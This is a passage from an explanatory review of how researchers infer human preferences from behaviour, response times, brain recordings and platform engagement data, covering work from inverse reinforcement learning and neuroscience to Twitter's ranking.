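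The full results are more favourable to learning than that. The exact method assumed nearly perfect behaviour. It scored 72% on average, but only 9% on two of the people who made random slips. Exact planning helps only when its assumption about the person is right, in which case it helps a great deal.

The network that started from nothing recovered almost none of the reward. Yet for each of the twelve people, it predicted moves in rearranged mazes better than any other method, getting between 62% and 73% right. The exact method predicted at most 26%, partly because several moves are often equally good. A researcher who chose the method with the most accurate predictions would therefore have chosen the one that had learned almost nothing about what anybody wanted, which Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows can happen.

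### Biases that give people away

Methods for inferring preferences are easier to check on simulated people than on real ones, as *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) explains. The experimenter chooses the simulated person's reward and can compare it with what the method infers. Testing a method on real people would require knowing what they truly want, and any way of finding out would rest on assumptions about their errors.

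Random lapses can reveal how strongly someone prefers an option, as with the woman who skipped the shop one evening in four. Chan and colleagues found that systematic biases can be informative too. In the cake example, a woman who discounts steadily by 0.9 plans to skip the cake if health is worth more than 6.7, and then skips it in the same cases, so her plan adds no information to her choice. The hyperbolic discounter plans to skip the cake if health is worth more than 9, but actually skips it only if health is worth more than 12. Her plan and choice together show whether health is worth less than 9 to her, between 9 and 12, or more than 12.

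Chan and colleagues also simulated a driver merging between two cars, with four possible rewards that the observer thought equally likely. A driver who looked seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the observer could do little better than guess. A driver who looked only three steps ahead would run off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed. An observer who knew how far ahead she looked could typically give the true reward a probability of about a half, up from a quarter.

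In small, randomly generated environments, seven of the eight kinds of error tested could make behaviour more informative about preferences than perfect planning. This result is for the best setting of each error, and many other settings made behaviour less informative.

The observer gets this benefit only if he knows about the bias. When he applied the Boltzmann rule to someone with a different bias, he could end up further from the truth than if he had ignored her behaviour and kept his initial guesses. But his model didn't have to be perfect. In many cases, assuming the right kind of bias at the wrong strength worked much better than using the Boltzmann rule. Mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another also did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness altogether.

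### How much a slightly wrong model matters

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that in the worst case, improving the model of a person need not improve the inferred reward. They consider actions that vary continuously, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any model and any set of recorded actions, they can construct a person whose behaviour differs arbitrarily little from the model but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. This person behaves oddly at exactly the angles that the observer recorded.

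Real people have no reason to be odd in just those places. Hong and colleagues therefore add a smoothness condition. Roughly, as the reward for something rises, an action that has started to become less popular must not become popular again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for instance, shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Under this condition,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model

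The error in the model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The number c measures how sharply the person's behaviour points to one reward over others. Halving the error in the model halves the limit on the squared error.

The limit can still be too high to be useful. Hong and colleagues also calculate the largest error in the model that a wrong discount factor could cause. With two actions, rewards no larger than 1, a true discount factor of 0.9 and an assumed one of 0.95, their formula limits the divergence only to 40 or less, which rules out almost nothing. In their simulations, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward.

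They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a spacecraft down to a landing pad. The program had to infer where the pad was. The players tended not to allow properly for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways, so a program that expected near-perfect play put the pad in the wrong place. The inferred position became steadily more accurate as the researchers blended more of the players' actual behaviour into the model.

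Few tests of human behaviour have a known right answer, but this one did because the game set the goal. That also makes the test less informative about ordinary life, because the researchers had to know where the pad was to work out how people play for a given pad.

Chan and colleagues' finding that a wrong model can be worse than none is consistent with this. An observer who applies the Boltzmann rule to a very short-sighted driver is using a model far from her behaviour, and Hong and colleagues' formula allows a large error in that case. Chan and colleagues found that a much smaller mistake, getting the kind of bias right but its strength slightly wrong, did much less damage.

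The formula also allows for informative biases, through c. If a perfect planner merges in the same way whatever she wants, her behaviour gives no evidence about her reward, so no positive c exists and the formula gives no guarantee, however good the model. With a bias that makes her behaviour depend on what she wants, a positive c can exist. Skalse and Abate's warning that a very slightly wrong model can lead to very large errors is about the worst case, as is Hong and colleagues' first theorem.

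### What people fail to notice

A shopper who compares three tins and ignores forty others hasn't rejected the forty. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) try to infer from behaviour what a person tends to overlook. In their model, a driver first decides which objects on the road to keep in mind, weighing how much each could improve her plan against the effort of thinking about it. Habit also affects this decision, so someone who learned to drive in southern California may ignore ice. The driver then makes the best plan for a road containing only the objects she kept in mind.

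Banerjee and colleagues simulated a driver who tends to ignore ice and applied ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to her behaviour. Even when the method could add a reward for driving on ice, it couldn't explain what she did. She crossed two icy patches about equally often, while the best-fitting model of a driver who likes ice mostly crossed only one of them and sometimes failed to reach the destination. If an observer's model of planning leaves out a bias and is otherwise held fixed, adding a false reward can't always account for the behaviour that the bias causes.

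Their own program recovered the attentional biases of 215 simulated drivers, using about twelve minutes of driving for each. The drivers were placed among human traffic in ten road scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. The researchers told the program what reward the drivers were pursuing, so it inferred only their errors, not their values. They leave inferring both together and testing the method on people for later work.

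Some biases were hard to detect even in simulation. In a simpler version of the task, hitting a parked car carried such a large penalty that drivers attended to parked cars whatever their habits, so their behaviour showed little sign of those habits.

When the reward is unknown, inattention looks like indifference. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone showing a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. She keeps the cup upright every time but passes at varying distances from a laptop. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been concentrating on the cup. In the paper's model, each feature of the task has a weight, which represents how much she cares about it, and its own β, which represents how reliably she attends to it. Her behaviour depends only on the product of the two. This is the same problem as with the shopper who cares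 a little and chooses carefully, but here it arises separately for every feature.

Merker and colleagues avoid this problem with a program that looks for features that vary unusually widely between demonstrations, reports which ones it is uncertain about, and requests more demonstrations with those in mind. In a trial with a real robot arm, people who received such an explanation gave more informative demonstrations than people who received no guidance.

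The method needs input beyond the demonstrations, because a language model first judges which features people are likely to care about. The robot's question may also affect the person's answer. Someone who had never thought about the laptop may start steering around it because the robot mentioned it.

### How far ahead people look

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, tested a model of limited planning on data from 52 people who guided a figure across a simulated road with traffic and 47 people who overtook cars on a simulated highway. The model contained several planners that shared one reward but planned different distances ahead, from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds on the highway. It learned from the data how to blend them in each situation.

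The researchers then used episodes kept out of training to check how often the action each method rated most likely was the one the person took.

| Method | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Several horizons, one blend per episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Several horizons, blend depends on the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Plain imitation, no reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

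Modelling foresight clearly improved predictions, and letting foresight vary with the situation improved them further. Plain imitation, which learns what people do without modelling a reward, still predicted best, though on the highway a simple rule based on the time left before a collision did just as well.

The better planner also changed the inferred values very little. The rewards inferred by the new and standard methods had an average correlation of about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for overtaking, not far from the correlation between repeated runs of the same method. The standard method may already have had the rewards about right, or both methods may share a mistake. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, because nobody knows what each participant wanted beyond a good score.

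The program partly separates what people want from how they plan. The reward it infers favours stepping forward over standing still in all ten kinds of road situation the researchers examined, although people mostly stood still in six of them. The planner accounts for the waiting in four of those six, but in the other two the program wrongly predicts that people will walk.

If the inferred foresight reflects something real about people, it should correlate with other measures of them. Kim and colleagues found that more anxious people's foresight varied less between situations, but the correlation was modest (−0.30) and no longer statistically significant after adjusting for people's scores. On the highway, more impulsive people changed their foresight more when another car was close, with a correlation of 0.42 after the same adjustment. The equivalent correlation for crossing the road was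 weaker and could be due to chance. The highway measure also varied a good deal between training runs, so these findings need repeating before anyone relies on them.

### How long a choice takes

People tend to choose slowly between options they value almost equally. The time a person takes to choose is therefore extra evidence of how strongly she prefers one option, and it can help reveal her preferences when her choices alone are not enough.

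The Boltzmann rule could not distinguish a shopper who values low-salt soup 1 unit more and has a β of 3 from one who values it 3 units more and has a β of 1. The drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, can tell them apart. It pictures a person accumulating noisy evidence until one option is ahead by a set margin a. If the evidence grows on average at a rate equal to the gap in value, d, then

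chance of choosing the better option = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ad))

average time taken = (a/d) × tanh(ad)

The first line is the Boltzmann rule with β = 2a, so being more careful means waiting for a bigger margin. The two shoppers choose alike because the product ad is 1.5 for both. But a/d is 1.5 for the first and 1/6 for the second, so the first takes nine times as long. This comparison works only if a given difference in value produces evidence at the same rate in both people.

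Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer make weaker assumptions in *Time Will Tell* (2021). They let a person's valuations fluctuate randomly in any pattern, and assume only that she chooses faster when her preference at that moment is stronger. They prove that if she chooses one option at least as often as the other within every possible time limit, then that option's average value to her is at least as high.

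Suppose a shopper mildly prefers leek soup on six days out of ten, by 1 unit, and strongly prefers tomato on the other four, by 3 units. On average, tomato is worth more to her by 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 units, but an observer who counts tins will conclude that she likes leek better. She chooses tomato quickly and hesitates over leek, so tomato is ahead for the first few seconds and leek is ahead by the end. The condition therefore fails for both soups, and an observer who applies it draws no conclusion instead of the wrong one.

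Response times help separate values from random fluctuations, but they don't reveal consistent mistakes. A shopper who misunderstands the word "light" on a tin of soup takes the wrong tin without hesitating, because she is sure she knows what it means. Someone who impulsively grabs a chocolate bar at the till also chooses quickly, and so seems to have a strong preference for chocolate. Habitual choices are fast too, even when little is at stake.

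### Predicting choices without modelling values

Other researchers have put prediction first and fitted very large models to very large sets of choices. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues presented the best-known example, Centaur, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They further trained a language model made by Meta on written records of 160 psychology experiments, containing more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than psychologists' specialised models did. It also did well when the researchers changed an experiment's cover story or structure.

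Centaur doesn't separate value from error and wasn't designed to. If it correctly predicted that a woman would choose the safe bet and then name a higher price for the long shot, the prediction wouldn't show which answer reflected her preference. Christiano's point that a perfect predictor reproduces people's mistakes applies here.

A good predictor can still help to find errors, because it shows how much of people's behaviour follows a pattern. Binz and colleagues used Centaur this way on an experiment in which people used several experts' ratings to pick the better of two products. They started with a simple rule for how people combine ratings, looked for choices that Centaur predicted but the rule missed, and revised the rule until it predicted about as well as Centaur. The revised rule is short enough for a person to read, but someone still has to decide whether a pattern in it is a mistake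 or a preference.

In a 2021 study of people's choices in nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles, Joshua Peterson, Thomas Griffiths and colleagues trained neural networks whose structure followed economic theories, with one curve for how much people value a prize and another for how they weigh its probability. The networks learned the shapes of the curves from the data, but the theory determined which curve counted as value, so an observer who doubts the theory has no reason to trust that label.

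Inferring preferences, rather than only summarising past behaviour, matters most when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the highest taxes on new cars in the world. The tax has hardly varied, so a model that only summarises past purchases has no data for predicting the effect of a cut. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues (2022) instead inferred what car owners wanted and simulated how they would behave under other taxes. They calculated that a lower tax on cars and a higher tax on petrol would make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

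That forecast depends on buyers choosing sensibly, given what they want. If people underestimate what they will spend on petrol when they choose a car, the model will treat the mistake as a preference for cars that use more fuel. It might still predict their purchases quite well, but the conclusion that most Danes would be better off would be less reliable.

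## Measuring value in the brain

If a car buyer's brain computes how much each car is worth to her, an observer might be able to measure those values and compare them with what she bought. Neuroscientists have found brain signals that vary as values would, but they disagree about what the signals measure. Some doubt that the brain computes such values at all.

### Dopamine and surprise

The best-understood signal comes from dopamine neurons, cells deep in the brain that release the chemical dopamine over wide areas. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) reviews recordings from monkeys that learned to touch a lever when a small light came on to get a little fruit juice. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst when the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If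 the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing dropped below its normal rate exactly when the juice was due.

An algorithm from reinforcement learning explains all three results. The learner keeps an estimate V of the reward to come, and at each step it compares that estimate with what happens:

error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

It then moves the estimate by a fraction of the error. Suppose a monkey that has seen the light expects juice worth 0.5, gets juice worth 1, and expects nothing afterwards. The error is 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.2, the estimate rises to 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. If no juice had come, the error would have been −0.5 and the estimate would have fallen to 0.4.

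After many trials the estimate reaches 1, and the juice no longer produces an error. The light still produces one, because it comes without warning and the monkey goes from expecting nothing to expecting juice. If γ is 0.9, the error at the light is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9.

Dopamine firing measures how a reward differs from what the animal expected, rather than the reward itself. When a monkey gets the juice it expected, these neurons don't respond, even though the monkey still drinks it. An observer watching them also couldn't tell juice from apple, because they respond to both in the same way. Schultz and colleagues point out that an animal with only this signal might learn to approach food when it is thirsty, so other parts of the brain probably distinguish between rewards.

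Drugs and electrodes can also produce the signal. Cocaine and amphetamine prolong dopamine's effects, and rats often choose electrical stimulation of the dopamine pathways over food and sex. In 2004 the neuroscientist David Redish proposed a model in which a drug adds a fixed amount to the error every time the user takes it. The error then never falls to zero, so the estimated value of taking the drug keeps rising, no matter how little the user enjoys it. If the model is right, this estimate really exists in the user's brain and predicts his behavior well, but few people would want a machine to act on it.

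### Juice at four to one

In *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad (2006) looked for neurons that track the value of a thing rather than new information about it. Monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. In one session, a monkey was indifferent between one unit of its favourite juice and 4.1 units of the other. If value is proportional to amount, the favourite was worth 4.1 times as much. Padoa-Schioppa (2010) notes in the slides *Choices, Values and Neurons* that such ratios vary with the animal, the juices and the session.

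The researchers recorded 931 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes, and 505 of them (54%) responded during the task. Some tracked the value of one of the juices on offer, some tracked which juice the monkey chose, and some tracked the value of the chosen juice, whichever it was. A neuron of the last kind would respond about equally whether the monkey chose one unit of its favourite juice or four units of the other. Fewer than 5% of the neurons responded to the side on which an offer appeared or to the monkey's movement.

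WashU Medicine, where Padoa-Schioppa works, calls this the first concrete evidence for the eighteenth-century idea that people choose by computing and comparing subjective values. But the 4.1 figure came from the monkey's choices, so neurons that track it match the monkey's revealed preference and can't independently show whether it chose well. If the monkey had misremembered how much juice a symbol stood for, the activity of its neurons would presumably have reflected the same error.

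The recordings also couldn't show that these neurons caused the choices, since they might have been registering a decision made elsewhere in the brain. Later experiments have largely resolved this doubt. In 2020 Sébastien Ballesta and colleagues, including Padoa-Schioppa, passed weak electric currents through the area while monkeys considered their offers. This shifted the monkeys' choices in the direction the researchers had predicted. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* reports that stimulation can also disrupt the comparison of two values without altering either value.

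Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, switched off a similar area in mice and found that the exchange ratio between two juices began to change erratically. Researchers can now watch many such cells at once under a microscope. In *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex is Agnostic to the Variable Encoding Scheme*, mice choose between juices by smell, with the odour indicating the juice and its strength indicating the amount.

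### A common scale in people

In people, researchers must mostly rely on brain scans, which measure changes in blood flow. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* describes evidence that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a neighbouring region behind the forehead, tracks how much people will pay for food in an auction. Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher, in *The Root of All Value* (2012), combined thirteen scanning studies and found that activity in one small part of this region tracked the value of several kinds of reward, including food and money. They concluded that the brain converts different rewards into a common currency, and suggested that scans might eventually be used to measure preferences.

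Each point in a brain scan averages the activity of a huge number of neurons, so the same spot could appear active for both food and money even if different neurons responded to each. In 2013 Daniel McNamee, Antonio Rangel and John O'Doherty trained a program to tell high values from low ones using the fine pattern of activity for one kind of good, then tested it on another kind. The program could still do this using activity from one part of the region. A nearby part had separate patterns for food and for other goods.

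The studies of a common currency mostly asked people about snacks, small sums of money and similar goods, which are easy to compare. Someone could have a single scale for these and still be unable to compare mining with librarianship. The findings therefore don't refute Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who deny that people can always weigh the things they care about against each other.

A neuron's firing rate also doesn't correspond to a fixed value. According to *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, neurons in monkeys that track an offer's value adjust to the range of values available. For example, a neuron that fires between 5 and 15 times a second would fire 15 times a second for three units of juice if offers ranged from zero to three units, but only 8 times a second if they ranged from zero to ten. The monkey's preferences don't change with the range, so the rest of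 its brain must correct for the adjustment, and an observer inferring value from the firing rate would have to correct for it too.

The signal is steadier within one setting. In *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant for changes of menu*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007) found that a neuron's response to a juice typically stayed the same when the monkey was offered a different alternative. This makes it possible to compare how much one monkey values different juices within a session, but not how much two people want the same thing.

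### Wanting without liking

In all these experiments, "subjective value" means whatever predicts choice or payment, not how pleasant the person or animal finds the reward. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has argued since the 1990s that the two come from different processes in the brain.

Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do, and Berridge uses these reactions to measure liking. He and Terry Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine in some rats' reward systems. These rats stopped eating and would have starved without help, yet they licked their lips as much as other rats when the researchers put sugar in their mouths. In a 2003 experiment, mice with unusually high dopamine ran faster to a sweet reward but showed no more sign of enjoying it. Berridge calls the process that dopamine drives "wanting", in quotation marks because it need not involve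 a conscious desire. He and Robinson think that in addiction "wanting" grows while liking stays the same or falls.

Most of this evidence comes from rodents, whose pleasure researchers infer from their facial expressions. If people work the same way, an observer needs to know whether his instrument measures wanting or liking. If the woman at the till had a strong wanting signal for the chocolate bar but a weak liking signal when she ate it, he might reasonably suspect that buying it was a lapse. But people also want things they never expect to enjoy. She wants her husband's blood pressure to be lower in ten years, and her enjoyment of dinner doesn't measure how much she wants that.

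### Habit and planning

Rats that have pressed a lever for food only a few times stop pressing it if the experimenter makes the food sickening. Anthony Dickinson and Christopher Adams found in the 1980s that after much longer training, rats may keep pressing for food they will no longer eat. They seem to have learned the action so well that it no longer depends on how much they value the food.

Nathaniel Daw and colleagues looked for a similar division in people in *Model-Based Influences on Humans' Choices and Striatal Prediction Errors* (2011). Seventeen people chose repeatedly between two symbols. The left symbol led to one pair of options 70% of the time and to a second pair 30% of the time, and the right symbol did the reverse. Participants then chose one option from the pair they reached and either won money or didn't.

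Suppose a woman picks the left symbol, reaches the second pair by the unlikely route, and wins. If she plans, and now values the second pair at 1 and the first at 0, the right symbol is worth 0.7 to her and the left 0.3, so she should switch. If she instead acts from habit, updating only the value of the action she took, with values starting at 0 and a learning rate of 0.2, the left symbol is worth 0.2 and the right 0, so she should pick left again. Participants' choices showed both tendencies, and activity in the striatum, which receives much of the brain's dopamine, reflected both estimates.

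If this is right, one person can have two values for the same option at once, and a scan that found both would not show which was her preference. However, Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare reported in 2020 that people who received fuller instructions for this kind of task planned almost all the time. Some of the behavior that looked like habit may have come from misunderstanding the task, a problem that also complicated the experiments with mugs.

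A habit may not involve a value estimate. In a 2025 study of mice, Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues found dopamine activity in one part of the striatum that depended on how unexpected a movement was, whether or not it earned a reward. This signal reinforced whatever the mouse had been doing repeatedly. If a similar signal leads a shopper to pick the same soup as last week, the shopper's brain has no estimate of the soup's value to measure.

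### The case against value signals

In *The Case Against Economic Values in the Orbitofrontal Cortex (or Anywhere Else in the Brain)* (2021), Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argue that the brain does not, by default, compute economic values on a common scale and use them to choose. Consistent choices are not evidence of such values, because utility theory does not require the brain to compute them.

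People can often choose without assigning each option a value. A shopper might compare two tins on salt alone and take the one with less. An animal can also learn a policy directly, by becoming more likely to repeat whatever turned out well, without storing what any option is worth. Hayden and Niv argue that choice without stored values fits much of the evidence for value signals. Neurons that fire more for better offers might be tracking something else that rises with value, such as how much attention an offer attracts or how eagerly the animal prepares to act.

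Padoa-Schioppa's group has replies to parts of this. The neurons hardly respond to movement, and their firing changes in proportion to value. In *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices under sequential offers*, Shi, Ballesta and colleagues (2022) call this powerful evidence that choices involve computing values. The stimulation experiments show that activity in the area affects choices. A common scale would also leave less to learn, since twenty foods have only twenty values but make 190 pairs, although an animal that learns a policy could also carry it over between similar foods.

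The replies are fairly convincing for monkeys that choose between juices. But these animals have had long training on a task in which two goods vary in amount, where an exchange ratio is most useful. Hayden and Niv's claim is about what brains do by default. Someone who buys a house, or decides whether to forgive her brother, may not use anything like the monkeys' method.

### Concepts with feelings attached

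In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016), AI safety researcher Kaj Sotala proposes a different target for an observer to look for. He starts from reinforcement learning. To estimate future reward, a brain has to group situations that lead to similar rewards, even when they look different. Sotala suggests that human values are the concepts this grouping produces. A person comes to value the concept for its own sake, and the pleasant or unpleasant feeling attached to it records at least part of its estimated value.

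A child who gets food, warmth and praise at her grandmother's might come to value family visits in this way, and still value them as an adult when she does all the cooking herself. Bad feelings spread too. Sotala gives the example of someone afraid of snakes who refuses an invitation to the zoo, then becomes anxious about any situation where someone might invite him. Similarly, a reinforcement learning program passes a low value back from a bad situation to the ones that lead to it.

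He also cites an experiment from Berridge's group on rats that dislike very salty water. When the researchers deprived them of salt, the rats began to want the water before they had tasted it in that state. Under the simple learning rule above, the water's estimated value would have risen only after at least one pleasant taste. Something in the rats' brains had recalculated the value from their bodily need.

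Sotala thinks a utility function is a poor definition of values because it describes which option a person picks and leaves out everything inside her that led to the choice. In one experiment, three-year-olds could point to a tray with five treats or a tray with two, and they often pointed to the five even though they knew they would get the tray they did *not* point to. Under a utility function that fits their choices, they prefer fewer treats, whereas in Sotala's account five treats feel better to them than two.

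His other example is about applying values to a new situation. American law once held that a landowner owned everything above the land, without limit. Aeroplanes made that unworkable, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld Congress's decision to treat the airways as public. Knowing only that people rank unlimited ownership above limited ownership doesn't help anyone decide how to treat aeroplanes. But someone who knew why people cared about owning land could see that a flight high above a farm takes away little of what the farmer values.

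Sotala proposes that a machine could map the feelings attached to a person's concepts, then estimate how rewarding she would find life in some new situation and how she would come to value it. But a machine could make almost any situation rewarding by altering her brain, so he would have it check its plans against her present values.

Sotala leaves out things that people want without liking because they seem to him closer to unwelcome compulsions than to what matters to people. He calls this a preliminary conjecture and bases it on intuition. The exclusion works well for a drug that no longer gives pleasure, but it doesn't settle the case of the chocolate, which the woman may both want and like at the till. "Liking" also means slightly different things in the two theories. Berridge measures pleasure in a taste, while Sotala's theory requires a good feeling about an idea, and a person can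 feel good about the idea of running a marathon but hate running one.

Sotala acknowledges that his account makes no new predictions yet and doesn't fully explain why people act against what they want to want. He also says the brain may have several learning systems, which he has not separated. If Daw and colleagues are right, the feeling attached to a concept might match one system's estimate and not the other's.

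### Telling an error from a preference

Shi and colleagues come closest to using neurons to identify a mistake. They note that inferring value from behaviour alone is circular, because observers say that people choose what they value most and then measure value by what people choose. A separate measure of value in the brain could avoid this circularity.

In 241 sessions, two monkeys chose between two juices that appeared either together or one after the other. When the offers came in sequence, the monkeys chose less consistently and tended to favour the second offer. They also took their favourite juice more often than their other choices implied. The favourite may have been worth more to them in those trials, or its value may have been the same and something went wrong later.

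To distinguish these, the researchers calculated an exchange ratio from the activity of 52 neurons that track value. During sequential choices, the neural ratio was lower than the ratio calculated from those choices, and about the same as the ratio from choices made with both juices in view. Suppose one unit of a monkey's favourite juice is worth 2 units of the other juice based on its choices with both in view, 2.4 based on its sequential choices, and 2 based on its neurons. If the monkey gives up 2.2 units for one unit of its favourite in a sequential choice, it loses 0.2 units by the neural measure. Shi and colleagues suggest that the monkeys sometimes lost track of their decision while they waited and fell back on the juice they usually preferred.

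Their account of the bias towards the second offer is less secure. Neurons that track the value of an offer responded in the same way whether it came first or second, so the bias seems to arise when the monkey compares the two. But the relevant correlations are only about 0.1 to 0.3. In one group of neurons, the average difference between the two orders was close to zero, even though the monkeys consistently favoured the second offer. The researchers can't explain this mismatch.

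Recordings can also help explain random lapses. *Neuronal origins of choice variability in economic decisions* (Padoa-Schioppa, 2013) found that when a monkey wavered between two nearly equal offers, its choice did not depend on fluctuations in the neurons that track each offer's value. Part of the variation came from a tendency to repeat earlier choices. This counts against the idea that the monkey's tastes changed slightly from trial to trial, an explanation that would fit the Boltzmann rule as well as random lapses do.

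These are real gains over behaviour alone, but researchers identified the neurons as value neurons because their firing matched choices. They therefore had to assume that choices in the simpler task mostly reveal what a monkey prefers. Some of the neurons fire less as an offer improves, and the researchers describe these as tracking value with the sign reversed. They know which sign is right only because they assume the monkey is trying to get the better drink. The same recordings would fit a monkey that chose like Armstrong and Mindermann's perverse chooser, who prefers coffee and always takes tea, if the labels were swapped.

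An observer must also decide that the value the brain computes early in a choice is the preference, and that anything that changes the outcome afterwards is an error. Few people would dispute this for a monkey that forgets which juice it picked. But a person might use the later stage to remember her husband's blood pressure and put back the tin she was about to buy. The recording would again show the final choice overriding an early value, but in her case the change would correct a mistake.

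A neural signal can show where in a choice a bias arises, but classifying that bias as an error or a preference requires a normative assumption. The mislabelled soup would probably get a high value in the woman's brain because she believes it is low in salt, so measuring that belief would be more useful than measuring the value. For the chocolate, even perfectly accurate measurements might show a low value at breakfast and a high one at the till.

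## What recommender systems and chatbots learn from their users

Companies can record what people click, how long they watch and which answers they rate highly. Recommender systems, the programs that choose what appears in a social media feed, use these records to predict what each person will engage with next. Chatbot developers use ratings to work out which answers people prefer. The records contain far more choices than any experiment or trade ledger, but what a developer learns from them depends on a model of the user, which is usually very simple.

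In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply to a tweet or linger on it for at least two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) points out that such a ranking relies on revealed preference, because it assumes that people want to see whatever they engage with.

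### One more video

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform that assumes people want whatever they consume to a party host who refills an empty bowl of crisps. The guest who emptied it may have loved the crisps, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. The paper assumes that the platform wants its users to be happy, so any harm in the model comes from misreading them rather than from greed.

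In the model, a woman has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and both use the same feed. The reflective self gets v from an average item for as long as it wants more, and after each item it still wants more with probability q. Each item also costs W, the worth of whatever she could have been doing instead. The impulsive self doesn't plan. With probability p, an item hooks it, and it moves on to the next one before the reflective self can stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. The reflective self decides whether to open the app at all, and it knows how the impulsive self will behave. An average visit then gives

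items seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items she wanted, and the second covers those she sees after she has had enough.

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8. She wants five items on average and gains 1 from each.

| Moreishness (p) | Items seen | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
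| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Her visits are longest when p is 5/6, where she sees ten items and gains nothing from them overall. At p = 0.9, a visit would last 14 items and leave her worse off by 4, so she stays away. Engineers who watched only the length of her visits would think every change had worked until she deleted the app.

Longer visits can also mean that the user is better off. If p is 0 and better content raises q to 0.875, she again sees eight items, but her welfare is 8 instead of 2. Moreish content can benefit her too, since gripping items may also be better ones. If v rises with moreishness, as 2 + 0.8p, her welfare rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, and then falls.

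Engagement can mislead even when nobody acts on impulse. A feed with v = 1.2, q = 0.9 and no moreishness keeps a user for ten items but gives her a benefit of only 2. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms use surveys to find out which of these cases applies to them. A platform could ask people how long they had meant to stay, for instance. At p = 0.75, the woman meant to see five items and saw eight. But a platform shouldn't simply minimise unwanted time, because someone who never visits has none. Surveys also produce far less data than clicks, so the researchers would use them mainly to check whether engagement and satisfaction rise together.

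Kleinberg and colleagues also have to choose which self's preferences count. They treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones, which is the same normative assumption as putting what the shopper wants at breakfast above what she wants at the till. This seems reasonable for someone who regrets how she spent her evening. But the impulsive self also gets something from each item, and an observer who counted that toward her welfare would object less to the long visits.

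### What Twitter showed and what users wanted

Milli and colleagues looked for a gap between engagement and considered preference on Twitter. Over two weeks in February 2023, they recruited 806 American users and had them install a browser extension, which collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants saw the two sets mixed in random order and answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

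The chronological set is needed for comparison because people choose whom to follow. Someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets under any ranking, so only the difference between the sets can show the effect of the ranking. The table gives that difference in standard deviations, a measure of how much answers typically vary.

| Measure | Ranked minus chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
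| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. Yet participants wanted the ranked tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones, and wanted the ranked political tweets slightly less. Engagement is therefore some evidence of what people want, but it seems to mislead most about politics, where an angry reply counts as a wish to see more.

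The ranked tweets left readers feeling more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness, the four emotions the survey asked about. The researchers had expected readers to be happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings partly by whether people come back.

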